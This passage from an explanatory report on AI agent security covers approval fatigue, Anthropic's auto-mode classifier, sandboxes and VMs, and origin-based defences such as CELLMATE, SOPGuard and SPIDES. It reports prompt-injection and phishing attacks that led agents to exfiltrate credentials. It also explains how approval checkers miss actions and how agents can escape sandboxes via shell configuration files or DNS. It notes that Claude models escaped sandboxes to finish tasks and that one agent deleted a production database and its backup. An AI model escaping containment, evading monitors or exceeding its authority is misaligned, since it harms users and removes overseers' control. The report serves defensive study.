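Confirmation helps only if users read the request and can recognise a bad one. Much of the data on this comes from Claude Code, which originally asked for approval before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of these prompts. By August, when it published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the figure had risen to 97%.

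A careful user will approve 97% of requests if 97% are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. An experiment in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

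Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people give each extra prompt less attention. But most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue can explain only part of the failure. The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at stake, though they knew someone was evaluating them.

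Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted the agent more. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for the agent to go off track. This takes less effort, but someone has to watch and understand what the agent is doing. Anthropic expects that to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several at once. Watching also does little to prevent an unwanted email, which the agent may send before anyone notices.

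Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Some of the users who reject a plan probably just want a different approach, but they must have read the plan to know that. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and describe the work at a level where users can have an opinion.

Approval therefore works best for actions that are rare, easy to understand and hard to undo. A payment is a good example, because the user can check the amount and the recipient, and stopping a payment is much easier than recovering the money. Approval works less well for web forms, because an office agent may submit dozens a day, and a user who has to approve each one will soon do so without reading.

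Approval also fails when the user can't judge the action. Anthropic launched Claude Code with approval prompts because most of its users are developers who can read commands. It didn't think prompts would work for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because Cowork's users can't be expected to interpret a line of code that searches folders and deletes files. Prompts in plain English can be hard to judge too. An employee who sees a request to connect a billing service may not know whether the finance department wants it.

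Asking for approval less often can leave gaps in protection. Perplexity's Comet asks before it clicks links, fills in forms or extracts data, then remembers the answer for the rest of the task, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025). If the agent reads a planted instruction later in that task, it may carry out that instruction under a permission the user gave earlier. A sandbox can also reduce approval requests by letting the agent work freely within fixed limits.

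### Letting a model approve

The main response to approval fatigue is to have another model check the agent's actions, since a model doesn't get tired. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's browser side panel also defaults to automatic approval, though users can choose to review every action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. A scanner checks the files, web pages and program output that Claude reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without review. A fast filter checks whether any other action looks dangerous, with instructions to block if in doubt. Anything it flags goes to a slower second stage, which reasons about the action before deciding whether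 to block it.

Both stages of the checker receive the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the content it has read. A hijacked agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and text on a web page can't reach the checker directly. When the checker blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

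Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. An overeager agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Stages used | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

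The second stage makes the system much less annoying by blocking about four harmless actions in a thousand instead of 85, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The checker catches about 83% of overeager actions, though with only 52 cases the true figure could plausibly be between about 70% and 91%.

Anthropic also ran the checker on the commands from its experiment with paid testers. The checker blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. It caught 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, so human review like theirs adds almost nothing to an automatic check.

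Evidence from normal use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### What automatic checks miss

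The counterargument is that any check based on probabilities will miss some cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and Claude might overwrite the project's history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried changing the checker's instructions to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

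A hijacked agent may also get more than one attempt. If it tries to send data out in three different ways, and the checker has an independent 5.7% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one succeeds before the limit of three consecutive blocks brings in a person is 1 − 0.943³, or about 16%. The risk is lower if the checker catches all three for the same reason, and higher if the attacker has practised against a copy of the checker.

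These figures may not carry over to agents that work through a screen. A checker can tell from the text of a command that it will delete a folder. But if it can't see the page, it can't tell whether a click will land on "Archive" or "Delete" unless something describes the button. Google's critic has a similar limitation because, as Parker acknowledges, shielding it from web content leaves it with less context.

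Comparing an action with the user's wishes also fails if the attacker has fooled the user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested this by emailing an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. Along with routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions of the prompt. Since the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect.

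Automatic approval is clearly safer than turning the prompts off, as many users do, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company describes auto mode as a layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

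## The case for sealing the machine

Training, detection and approval are all meant to keep an agent from choosing a harmful action, while sealing the machine limits what the agent can do even if an attacker has manipulated it. Anthropic recommends building this containment before working on the model's behaviour, because a fixed boundary still applies when every probabilistic check has failed.

In Anthropic's phishing test, Claude's defences failed because the instruction came from the user. A network rule that blocked the outside address would have stopped the theft, and so would a file rule that kept the employee's cloud credentials away from Claude.

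A boundary also limits the damage when there is no attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. It finds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions, often in ways nobody thought to forbid.

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* applies the same idea to the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. A harness can guide what the agent tries, but NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for running agents, wants the firm limits to come from the environment around the harness. The harness should therefore start inside the sandbox. If the sandbox is only one of the agent's tools, the agent can choose not to use it. NVIDIA accepts that the people who write the limits may get them wrong.

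According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an agent's blast radius includes its credentials, file permissions, network routes and any services that will act on its behalf. A warning in the prompt does not remove any of them.

Operating systems have long been designed not to trust their users. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the model to an untrusted user and the program that runs it to the kernel, which allows or denies each request. They examined four popular agents, including OpenClaw, and found that all four enforced their file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes over that code may therefore be able to bypass the rules.

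### Layers of isolation

A program uses system calls, which are requests to the kernel, for almost anything outside its own memory, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. The layers of isolation differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

The lightest layer restricts one program and everything it starts. On Linux, seccomp filters the system calls a program can make, and Landlock restricts the files it can open. Seatbelt does a similar job on Mac. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that checks inside the agent's own software can't replace these limits, because they can inspect the command the agent proposes but can't track what a program does once the command has started it. Attackers exploit this by having a permitted command call a forbidden one. The operating system's limits also apply to any program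 that a permitted command starts.

Containers normally share the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. gVisor reduces this exposure by running a second kernel, as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. This second kernel intercepts the container's system calls, which slows the container somewhat. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but warns that gVisor's guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

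MicroVMs and full VMs each run their own kernel. Firecracker, a widely used system for microVMs, starts one in the low hundreds of milliseconds. NVIDIA finds that the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model to respond.

*SideKernel* (2026) lists one more place for the boundary, inside a language runtime such as WebAssembly or the Java virtual machine. That works for code written to run there, but a computer-use agent mostly needs ordinary desktop programs.

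Even a VM may not contain the most capable agents. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) relays a warning from Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf VM can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills because it exposes too much software to attack. Giving the VM a display, which a computer-use agent usually needs, exposes more software.

### Files, network and fresh starts

A new VM contains none of the user's files. To give the agent files to work on, the user mounts a folder from the host, which makes it appear inside the VM. Claude Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, readable and writable, or writable with deletion blocked. An agent that summarises contracts only needs to read them, so the user can mount their folder as read-only, which prevents a hijacker from altering the originals.

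Symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, are a well-known risk with mounts. A link inside an approved folder might point to the user's private keys. The software has to follow the link before it checks whether the agent may open the file, because if it checked only the link's own path, it would give the agent access to the keys.

NVIDIA's security testers treat three limits as mandatory:

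- The agent can't connect to arbitrary sites.
- It can't write files outside its workspace.
- It can't change configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace.

The rules on where an agent can write files are meant to stop it from escaping the sandbox. On many computers, for example, a file called .zshrc runs automatically whenever the user opens a terminal. If a hijacked agent can add a line to it, that line will later run outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions. An agent's own settings files can be just as dangerous because they may contain hooks, commands that the harness runs at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA wants users to edit these files by hand, with no option to approve a change that the agent proposes.

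In its list, NVIDIA recommends limits on reading but does not require them. This makes some sense, because a file is of little use to an attacker until it leaves the machine, but much then depends on the network rules.

Egress control usually blocks every outgoing connection except those to the few destinations the task needs. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, checks each request against the list of allowed destinations. NVIDIA says the agent must have no access to the controls that enforce this. It also recommends sending address lookups only to trusted servers, since attackers can hide data in the lookups, as Trail of Bits did. Data can also leave through permitted sites, so Anthropic now regards allowing a domain as allowing everything a program can do there.

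NVIDIA advises asking the user every time the agent tries to act outside its limits and never saving the answer, because an attacker can reuse a permission that the user gave for a good reason. Comet saves an approval for the rest of a task, which would go against this advice.

Finally, the owner can start each session in a new environment and delete it afterwards. Long-running sandboxes collect downloaded code, saved passwords and documents from earlier projects, so a hijacker gets more from an old one. If building a new environment for every task is too slow, NVIDIA suggests rebuilding on a schedule, such as weekly for a VM.

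Tight limits also reduce the quality of an agent's work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites one organisation's account of a year of internal use, in which agents with too little access made decisions from incomplete information, while broad permissions turned small mistakes into large ones. This is a single anecdote, but anyone who seals an agent faces the same trade-off.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

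#### A throwaway container

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last only for that session, and nothing runs on the user's computer. This setup mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from each other.

A failure there can do very little damage, but Claude can also do very few kinds of work, because it has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's files.

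#### An operating-system sandbox

Claude Code has to work with the files on a programmer's machine. When users began paying less attention to its approval prompts, Anthropic added a sandbox built from Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside it, Claude can read files and write within the workspace, but has no network access by default. Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

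The sandbox has large gaps by default. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, it is off until the user turns it on. It covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. Claude can also ask to run a command outside the sandbox.

Commands inside the sandbox can read most of the machine, including the file of cloud credentials that the phishing prompt asked for. Unless the user adds a rule against reading that file, only the network limit would stop a thief from getting the credentials. Auto mode is now the default on most plans but the sandbox is not, so many users probably have Anthropic's automatic checker without the sandbox it was meant to work inside.

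#### A virtual machine

Anthropic didn't expect Cowork's users to judge whether a command was safe, so it wanted a boundary that never depended on their approval. The first version of Cowork ran in a full VM on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel. Claude could see only two folders on the host, the workspace folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude settings. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords and keys.

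At first Cowork's agent loop, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, also ran inside the VM. This had a security advantage. Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injection or a tired user can get it to make an exception. Cowork had no outside process that could make such exceptions.

But whenever the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop out to the host and left code execution in the VM. It also moved out the connectors that run on the user's machine, partly because some needed to work with other local programs.

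Anthropic considers the change's effect on security minimal because the VM still limits the files and network that Claude's code can use. But the VM no longer controls Claude's own file reads, file writes and web fetches, which Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says happen directly on the host under the application's permission system. A flaw in that system could expose files that the VM would have hidden.

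The VM also kept out the customer's security software. Many companies run endpoint detection programs that monitor their computers for signs of attack, but these programs can detect Cowork's VM only as one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but acknowledges that the logs don't replace live monitoring.

#### The move to the cloud

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic began running all new Cowork tasks on its individual plans in the cloud and removed the setting that kept them on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* directs people who want to work locally to Claude Code. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee whose reasons for the change had little to do with security. The employee said that users disliked the VM's effect on disk space, battery and performance, and that work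 stopped when they closed their laptops.

The new design nevertheless seals the machine more tightly in several ways. Each session has its own sandbox, which Anthropic creates at the start and destroys at the end, and sandboxes share no state. The agent loop again runs inside the sandbox, along with the code. All traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which the software inside can't reconfigure, and the sandbox can't contact private addresses on the customer's network. The sandbox holds only tokens that expire within hours. The tokens for connectors to services such as Gmail stay on Anthropic's other servers, which call those services for the sandbox.

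If Claude needs a file from the user's computer, it has to request it through the desktop app, which fetches a copy from a folder the user has connected. Claude can't reach those folders while the app is closed. But the contents of any file Claude opens now go to Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that cloud tasks use and add to the same memory as the user's chats, while tasks on the user's computer have no memory. A prompt injection that reaches this memory may therefore outlast the sandbox.

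### Keeping the supervisor away from the agent

All these designs need a component that decides which requests to allow, and an attacker who takes over that component can change the rules. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source program for running agents in sandboxes, originally put this component inside the sandbox with the agent. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes the April 2026 design, in which a proxy intercepted each outgoing connection, identified the program that had opened it and checked the destination against the owner's policy. The proxy blocked and logged any connection that no rule allowed.

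NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes the current version, in which each sandbox has a supervisor outside the agent's workload. The supervisor can examine individual web requests as well as their destinations, so an owner can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. It also keeps real credentials out of the sandbox. Owners can set a limit and use a tool based on formal logic to check whether a policy permits any action beyond it. If the policy does, the tool gives an example.

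NVIDIA fixes the rules for files and processes when it creates a sandbox. Administrators can change the network rules while the agent is running, which is convenient when a task turns out to need another site.

For companies, NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* proposes a separate VM for each employee, with the network closed by default, human approval for actions that change anything, and a central log. Hijacking one employee's agent then shouldn't expose a colleague's accounts.

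### Airlock

Moving the supervisor into another container or VM helps only if the agent can't break out and take over the host that runs both. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft (2026) assume in *Airlock* that it might, so their design puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential VMs. A host can normally read the memory of its VMs, but the processor and its firmware prevent this for confidential VMs. Even an attacker who controls the host's operating system can't read or alter the supervisor's memory.

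The system works as follows:

1. The owner lists the sites the agent may contact and the files it may read or write, and supplies any credentials. The supervisor's VM keeps all of this.
2. The firmware checks the software that each VM has loaded. It then lets the agent's VM share memory with the supervisor's VM and with nothing else. The agent's VM has no network connection or disk that it can use independently.
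3. When the agent tries to open a web page, its VM passes the request to the supervisor through the shared memory. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request, opens the connection itself and relays the data.
4. File requests take the same route. The supervisor's VM controls the disk and checks each request against the owner's rules before serving it.
5. The supervisor's VM logs file operations and connections, and copies the log to a ledger outside the device that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The agent can't open a new HTTPS connection, the encrypted kind that most websites use, until the ledger has recorded it.

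If the agent escapes its container and takes over the kernel of its own VM, it can send any request it likes, but only to the supervisor, which applies the same rules as before. The agent still cannot edit the log.

If the attacker then takes over the supervisor's VM too, the rules no longer protect anything. The earlier log entries survive in the outside ledger, except perhaps for the last few seconds of file accesses, address lookups and unencrypted web requests. An investigator could still reconstruct much of what happened before the takeover.

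Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with a single confidential VM on a small development board. They reported losses below 15% for file operations and small network messages, and much higher losses for large transfers.

| Measurement | One VM | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs | 12% faster |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs | 118% slower |
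| Average time for a whole task, without the ledger | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 7% slower |
| Average time for a whole task, with the ledger | 85.7 s | 95.0 s | 11% slower |

The rate of data transfer through sockets, the channels that programs use for network traffic, fell by 51–70%. File operations also had one bad case, in which throughput fell by 35% when a program saved each small write to disk before continuing.

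Whole tasks slowed down less because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. These figures come from OpenClaw running 12 benchmark tasks six times each, and the number of steps it took varied between runs. The disk-heavy tasks finished slightly faster under Airlock, so small differences in the averages mean little. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were right. The tasks also didn't test agents that stream a live desktop to a remote viewer, which the loss of throughput might affect more.

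The prototype also lacked the hardware the design depends on. No commercial processor with Arm's version of confidential computing was available, so the board imitated it in software. The timings are therefore approximate, and the researchers expect real chips to be faster. The security argument holds only if the eventual hardware and firmware work as specified, the supervisor's software handles hostile requests correctly, and the owner chooses sensible rules.

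Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution about the supervisor's software. Across its products, the established hypervisors and system-call filters held up, while the parts Anthropic built around them had flaws. Airlock adds about 12,600 lines of new code, most of it in the firmware or the supervisor's VM, where a mistake could break the seal.

### What sealing does for signed-in accounts

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude "misuse of authorized remote services" from Airlock's guarantees. A hijacked agent in a signed-in session commits this kind of misuse. If the agent's job is to answer mail, the supervisor will relay a request to forward the inbox to a stranger just as it would relay a reply the user asked for.

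OpenShell's separate rules for reading and writing would help an agent that only needs to read, but they can't distinguish a good reply from a bad one. NVIDIA lists this problem among the common gaps in agent security, since an allowed service can move data or have other effects beyond the owner's controls.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an agent that deleted a company's production database and then its backup, using a credential that both systems accepted. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented this if the agent could still reach both systems.

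An attacker inside the sandbox may also be able to steal the session. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026), which presents a VM setup for programming agents, assumes that an attacker might gain full control of the VM. The host's files and unrelated credentials would be safe, but the attacker could steal and use any session token inside the VM. The setup leaves internet access on by default so that agents can download software, which also gives an attacker more places to send the token.

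Cowork avoids some of this by keeping connector tokens out of its cloud sandbox, but its browser is outside the sandbox, in the desktop app on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* warns that any site the user signs in to there remains available to Claude in later sessions. Users can also import cookies from their usual browser. Every site on the import list is selected by default, including banking and email sites, which the app labels and lists first.

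For desktop programs, Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states, "Computer use has no sandbox between Claude and your applications." Claude asks before using each program, and Anthropic blocks some kinds by default, such as trading platforms. These permissions can overlap unexpectedly, so clicking a link in the mail program may open Chrome even if the user hasn't let Claude use Chrome, although Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the window. Cowork's strongest boundary is therefore around the code Claude runs, and the signed-in accounts are outside it.

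Sealing still gives a signed-in agent useful protection. If the agent opens a malicious attachment inside a VM, the malware has to escape the VM before it can affect the user's laptop. The accounts in the user's everyday browser are out of reach unless the user also signs in to them inside the VM. Agents in separate VMs can't read each other's cookie files, so a support agent can't expose the finance agent's account that way, as it could on a shared machine.

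Network limits can also stop some attacks that have worked. In the theft from Hacker News, Operator typed the user's email address into a page the attacker had built. If the machine had allowed only GitHub and Hacker News, that page would never have loaded. The attacker would have needed another way to get the address, such as a public comment on GitHub, and Operator might have asked the user before posting one. The same limits would have been less effective against the attack on Comet, because it delivered the stolen login code in a reply on Reddit, the site the user was already reading.

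A protected log helps only partly with the cleanup. Airlock's ledger would record when the agent connected to the mail service, but not which messages it forwarded or whether it approved an application's request for access.

Sealing the machine gives its full benefit when a task needs no account, because a hijacked agent then has nothing of the user's except the files in its workspace. One example is NVIDIA's safest category of agent work, which is programming with disposable data, no production credentials and a restricted network. But if the user in the earlier example signs in to all ten accounts inside one sealed machine, a single hijack still exposes all ten.

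## The case for keeping accounts apart

Isolating a machine does not separate the accounts on it from each other. Some researchers and browser makers therefore think the most important boundary is the one between accounts.

The simplest way to keep accounts apart is to give each one its own browser profile or virtual machine and let the agent work in only one at a time. As a similar short-term fix, Trail of Bits recommends that browser makers run the agent's tools in a separate browser with none of the user's cookies, where the user would log in again whenever a task needed an account. The firm admits that this removes much of the convenience people want from an agentic browser. It also suggests one narrow tool for each service, such as a tool that only handles Gmail, but an agent might need dozens of these and still couldn't work on an unfamiliar site.

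Many tasks, such as sorting out a missing delivery, need more than one account. Completely separating the accounts would block these tasks as well as theft. Supporters of separation have therefore developed rules that limit either what the agent may do at each site during a task or which data it may carry from one account to another.

### Limiting what the agent may do at each site

A user may be happy for an agent to spend up to $50 on Amazon, but that limit is hard to turn into a rule about clicks. A click at (246, 1023) might place an order on one page and enlarge a photo on another, and buttons move when the window changes size. Blocking a page doesn't work well either, because an agent can often reach it by another route, such as a search engine.

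CELLMATE, a system built by Meng and colleagues, checks the HTTP requests a browser sends rather than the clicks that cause them. A click usually changes nothing in an account until the site's server receives a request, and requests have much more stable meanings than clicks. On GitLab, which hosts software projects, sending data to one particular address adds an SSH key to the user's account, whichever button triggered the request. Whoever holds the matching private key can then use the account's code.

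A site's developers know what each request does, but the browser doesn't. Meng and colleagues want each site to publish an "agent sitemap", a file that gives every security-relevant request a name and a description. The developers, or another trusted party such as an employer, then use those names to write a set of possible policies. Part of the example for Amazon looks like this:

| Request | Name in the sitemap | Policy |
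|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
| Send a change to the cart | UpdateCart | Allow |
| Send the final order | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is no more than a set amount |

Before the agent starts a task, a language model reads the user's request and predicts which sites the agent will need. For each site, it picks the smallest set of policies that would let the agent finish. If the user wants to see their cart and check out if it comes to less than $50, the model should choose permission to view the cart and permission to order, with a $50 limit. The model reads only the user's request and the list of policies, so planted text on a web page can't influence the choice. The user reviews the chosen policies, which then stay fixed until the user changes them. If the request doesn't make clear which site to use, the agent gets no access.

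A browser extension enforces the policies by intercepting every request. Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total, so to enforce a spending limit, the extension has to read the total from the checkout page and store it. An agent could still get around a $50 limit by placing two $49 orders, so a policy can also limit the number of orders.

Meng and colleagues tested how well models choose policies on 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right set more than 94% of the time in every category. They did less well on the 32 shopping tasks that also required details such as a spending limit, getting everything right 81–97% of the time. A missing permission only stops the task, but an unnecessary one lets a hijacker do more. In one error, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart and chose permission to add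 items to the cart.

The researchers tested security with the GitLab attacks from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents. They replaced the agent with scripts that carried out the attacker's goals, as if the hijack had already succeeded. The user's task was to comment on an issue or upvote it, so the policy allowed reading and writing issues. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks, which included deleting a project, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker's SSH key.

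This is strong evidence that the limits hold even when an attacker fully controls the agent, which training can't guarantee. But each of the 12 goals required an action that the policy forbade. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's attacks on Reddit, most of which have the agent post harmful comments where it is supposed to comment. CELLMATE doesn't examine the contents of permitted comments, so a hijacked agent that is allowed to read and write GitLab issues could presumably copy a confidential issue into a public one.

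The checks add little time. Loading a series of GitLab pages took 13.9 seconds without CELLMATE, 7.25% longer with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 15% longer with 300. As with Airlock, the wait for the model would hide most of this delay.

CELLMATE would have stopped the theft from Hacker News. The user's task named only GitHub, so the browser would have refused requests to other sites. CELLMATE helps less when a task legitimately covers several accounts. If the user asks the agent to read a shopping list in Gmail and add the items to an Amazon cart, CELLMATE can stop the agent from placing an order, but it doesn't track whether an item came from the user's list or from a stranger's email. Meng and colleagues put data tracking outside the scope of their design.

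A guard that reads requests also can't check every channel. Many sites send live updates through WebSockets, connections whose messages often use the site's own private format. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that desktop programs are even harder to check, because their clicks don't all pass through a common layer of requests that a guard could read.

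### Chrome's limits on origins

Google has a coarser version of the same idea for the agent in Chrome. Parker describes "Agent Origin Sets", which sort the origins relevant to a task into read-only origins and read-writable ones, where the agent may also click and type. A gating function that receives no web content assigns origins to each group. Chrome doesn't show the model frames from origins outside both groups, such as unrelated adverts.

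Before the agent opens a new origin, a version of the User Alignment Critic checks that the task requires it. Chrome also allows addresses written by the model only if they are known and public, because a hijacked agent could hide stolen data in a made-up address.

This design needs no cooperation from websites, but it is much less precise than CELLMATE. An agent with permission to write on a shopping site can click either "Add to wishlist" or "Buy now", and Google relies on confirmation prompts to distinguish between the two.

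When Parker described the design in December 2025, Chrome had only a simpler version that tracked the read-writable group. Google planned to adjust the rest after seeing how the limits affected people's tasks. It launched the agent the next month, as Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported, and by October it had extended the feature to paying subscribers in India, according to Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

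### Limiting what data may pass between accounts

Trail of Bits proposes a simple rule for data. The browser keeps a list of the origins that have contributed to the conversation, including every page the agent has loaded and every file the user has attached. Each file counts as a separate origin. What the agent may do next depends on the length of the list:

- With no origins on the list, the agent can send requests anywhere.
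- With one origin, it can send requests only to that origin.
- With several, it can't send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

Under this rule, Operator could not have gone from the GitHub issue to Hacker News. A web search returns text from many sites at once, so the agent could search only while the list was empty.

The rule doesn't rely on a model's judgement, so planted text can't defeat it by misleading a model. It is also very strict. An agent that has read the user's mail can't open the shop's website, and attaching two PDFs stops the agent from browsing at all. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a direction for research and hasn't tested it on real tasks.

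#### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues also focus on origins but track each piece of data separately. They first measured the problem with a benchmark, SOPBench. In its attacks, all five browsers leaked data from one page to another. The benchmark pairs ten kinds of private page with five destinations, for 50 combinations: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Together, the browsers ran six models. The researchers repeated each combination 100 times on the three open-source browsers but only three times on Comet and Atlas, which they had to operate by hand. They counted a run as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

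The results depended heavily on the destination. The BrowserOS browser, running GPT-5.4, leaked data to Reddit pages in 3–42% of runs, depending on the type of private page. On Google Forms, where the attacker controls the form, it leaked data in 81–100% of runs. Those rates are for handwritten injections. When another model refined the injections over repeated attempts, the Reddit range rose to 31–73%. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked data in 29 of its 30 runs on Google Forms.

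The researchers then built a defence, SOPGuard, into BrowserOS. It works as follows:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the data with a label that records the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new from stored data, such as a summary or a total, SOPGuard works out which items went into it. The new item receives all of their labels.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
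4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the agent and shows the user a pop-up naming the origins, with buttons to approve or deny the transfer.

For example, suppose the agent reads a balance at a bank and a price at a shop, subtracts one from the other, and starts to type the answer into a form at the shop. The answer carries both the bank's label and the shop's. The bank's label doesn't match the shop, so the user has to approve the entry.

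The second step is the hardest. SOPGuard relies on the agent's own model to identify which items it used, because giving every new item the label of every site visited would be safer but would interrupt the user constantly. The protection therefore depends partly on the judgement of a model that an attacker may be trying to mislead.

So far this seems to work reasonably well. Wang and colleagues compared the labels with those chosen by human annotators, dividing the number of labels the two sets shared by the number of distinct labels across both. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match, with data from up to ten origins. The researchers also planted text designed to make the model attribute the stolen data to the attacker's page. This raised the leak rate only slightly, though they accept that a better attack may exist.

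On the original SOPBench tests, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to 0.00. Tasks took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer, and the agent's success on four sets of ordinary tasks didn't measurably change. But Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the result shows only that nothing crossed between origins without a prompt. Real users may approve bad transfers. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, although they saw prompts much more often than SOPGuard's users would.

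SOPGuard also runs its check when the agent types or fills in text. Data can leave in other ways, such as in the URL of a page the agent opens, and the published tests don't show whether SOPGuard would catch that.

#### SPIDES

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) argues that an origin is the wrong unit for these rules. A page of an online shop may contain the shop's own prices, strangers' reviews and the user's saved card number. All three have the same origin, but only the reviews are untrusted, and only the card number is secret.

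SPIDES therefore gives each element of a page two labels. One marks whether the content is trusted, and the other lists its permitted readers, which can be the user and any number of origins. The site's operator adds these labels to the page's code, and the user keeps a list of operators whose labels SPIDES should accept. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

The agent at first sees placeholders instead of untrusted or private content. On the shop's page, it might see the price as normal, but "[var_2]" in place of the latest review and "[var_3]" in place of the card number. It can handle a placeholder in three ways. It can pass the hidden value along without reading it, for instance by entering the card number in a form. It can send a question about the value to a second model, which has no tools, and get the answer back as another placeholder. Or it can read the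 value directly.

SPIDES also keeps a label for everything the agent has seen, so looking at an item has lasting consequences. After the agent reads a stranger's review, all its later decisions count as untrusted. The list of permitted readers can only shrink. If the agent's data may go to readers R and it looks at an item with readers S, its data may afterwards go only to R ∩ S, the readers in both sets.

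SPIDES then applies these rules to what the agent does:

- Clicking, submitting a form or opening a page on a trusted site might use the user's account, so nothing untrusted may have influenced the action.
- Typing without submitting, or doing anything on an untrusted site, can only send data. The agent may go ahead if nothing untrusted has influenced the action, or if the site is a permitted reader of all the data involved.
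- If an action breaks these rules, the user has to approve it.

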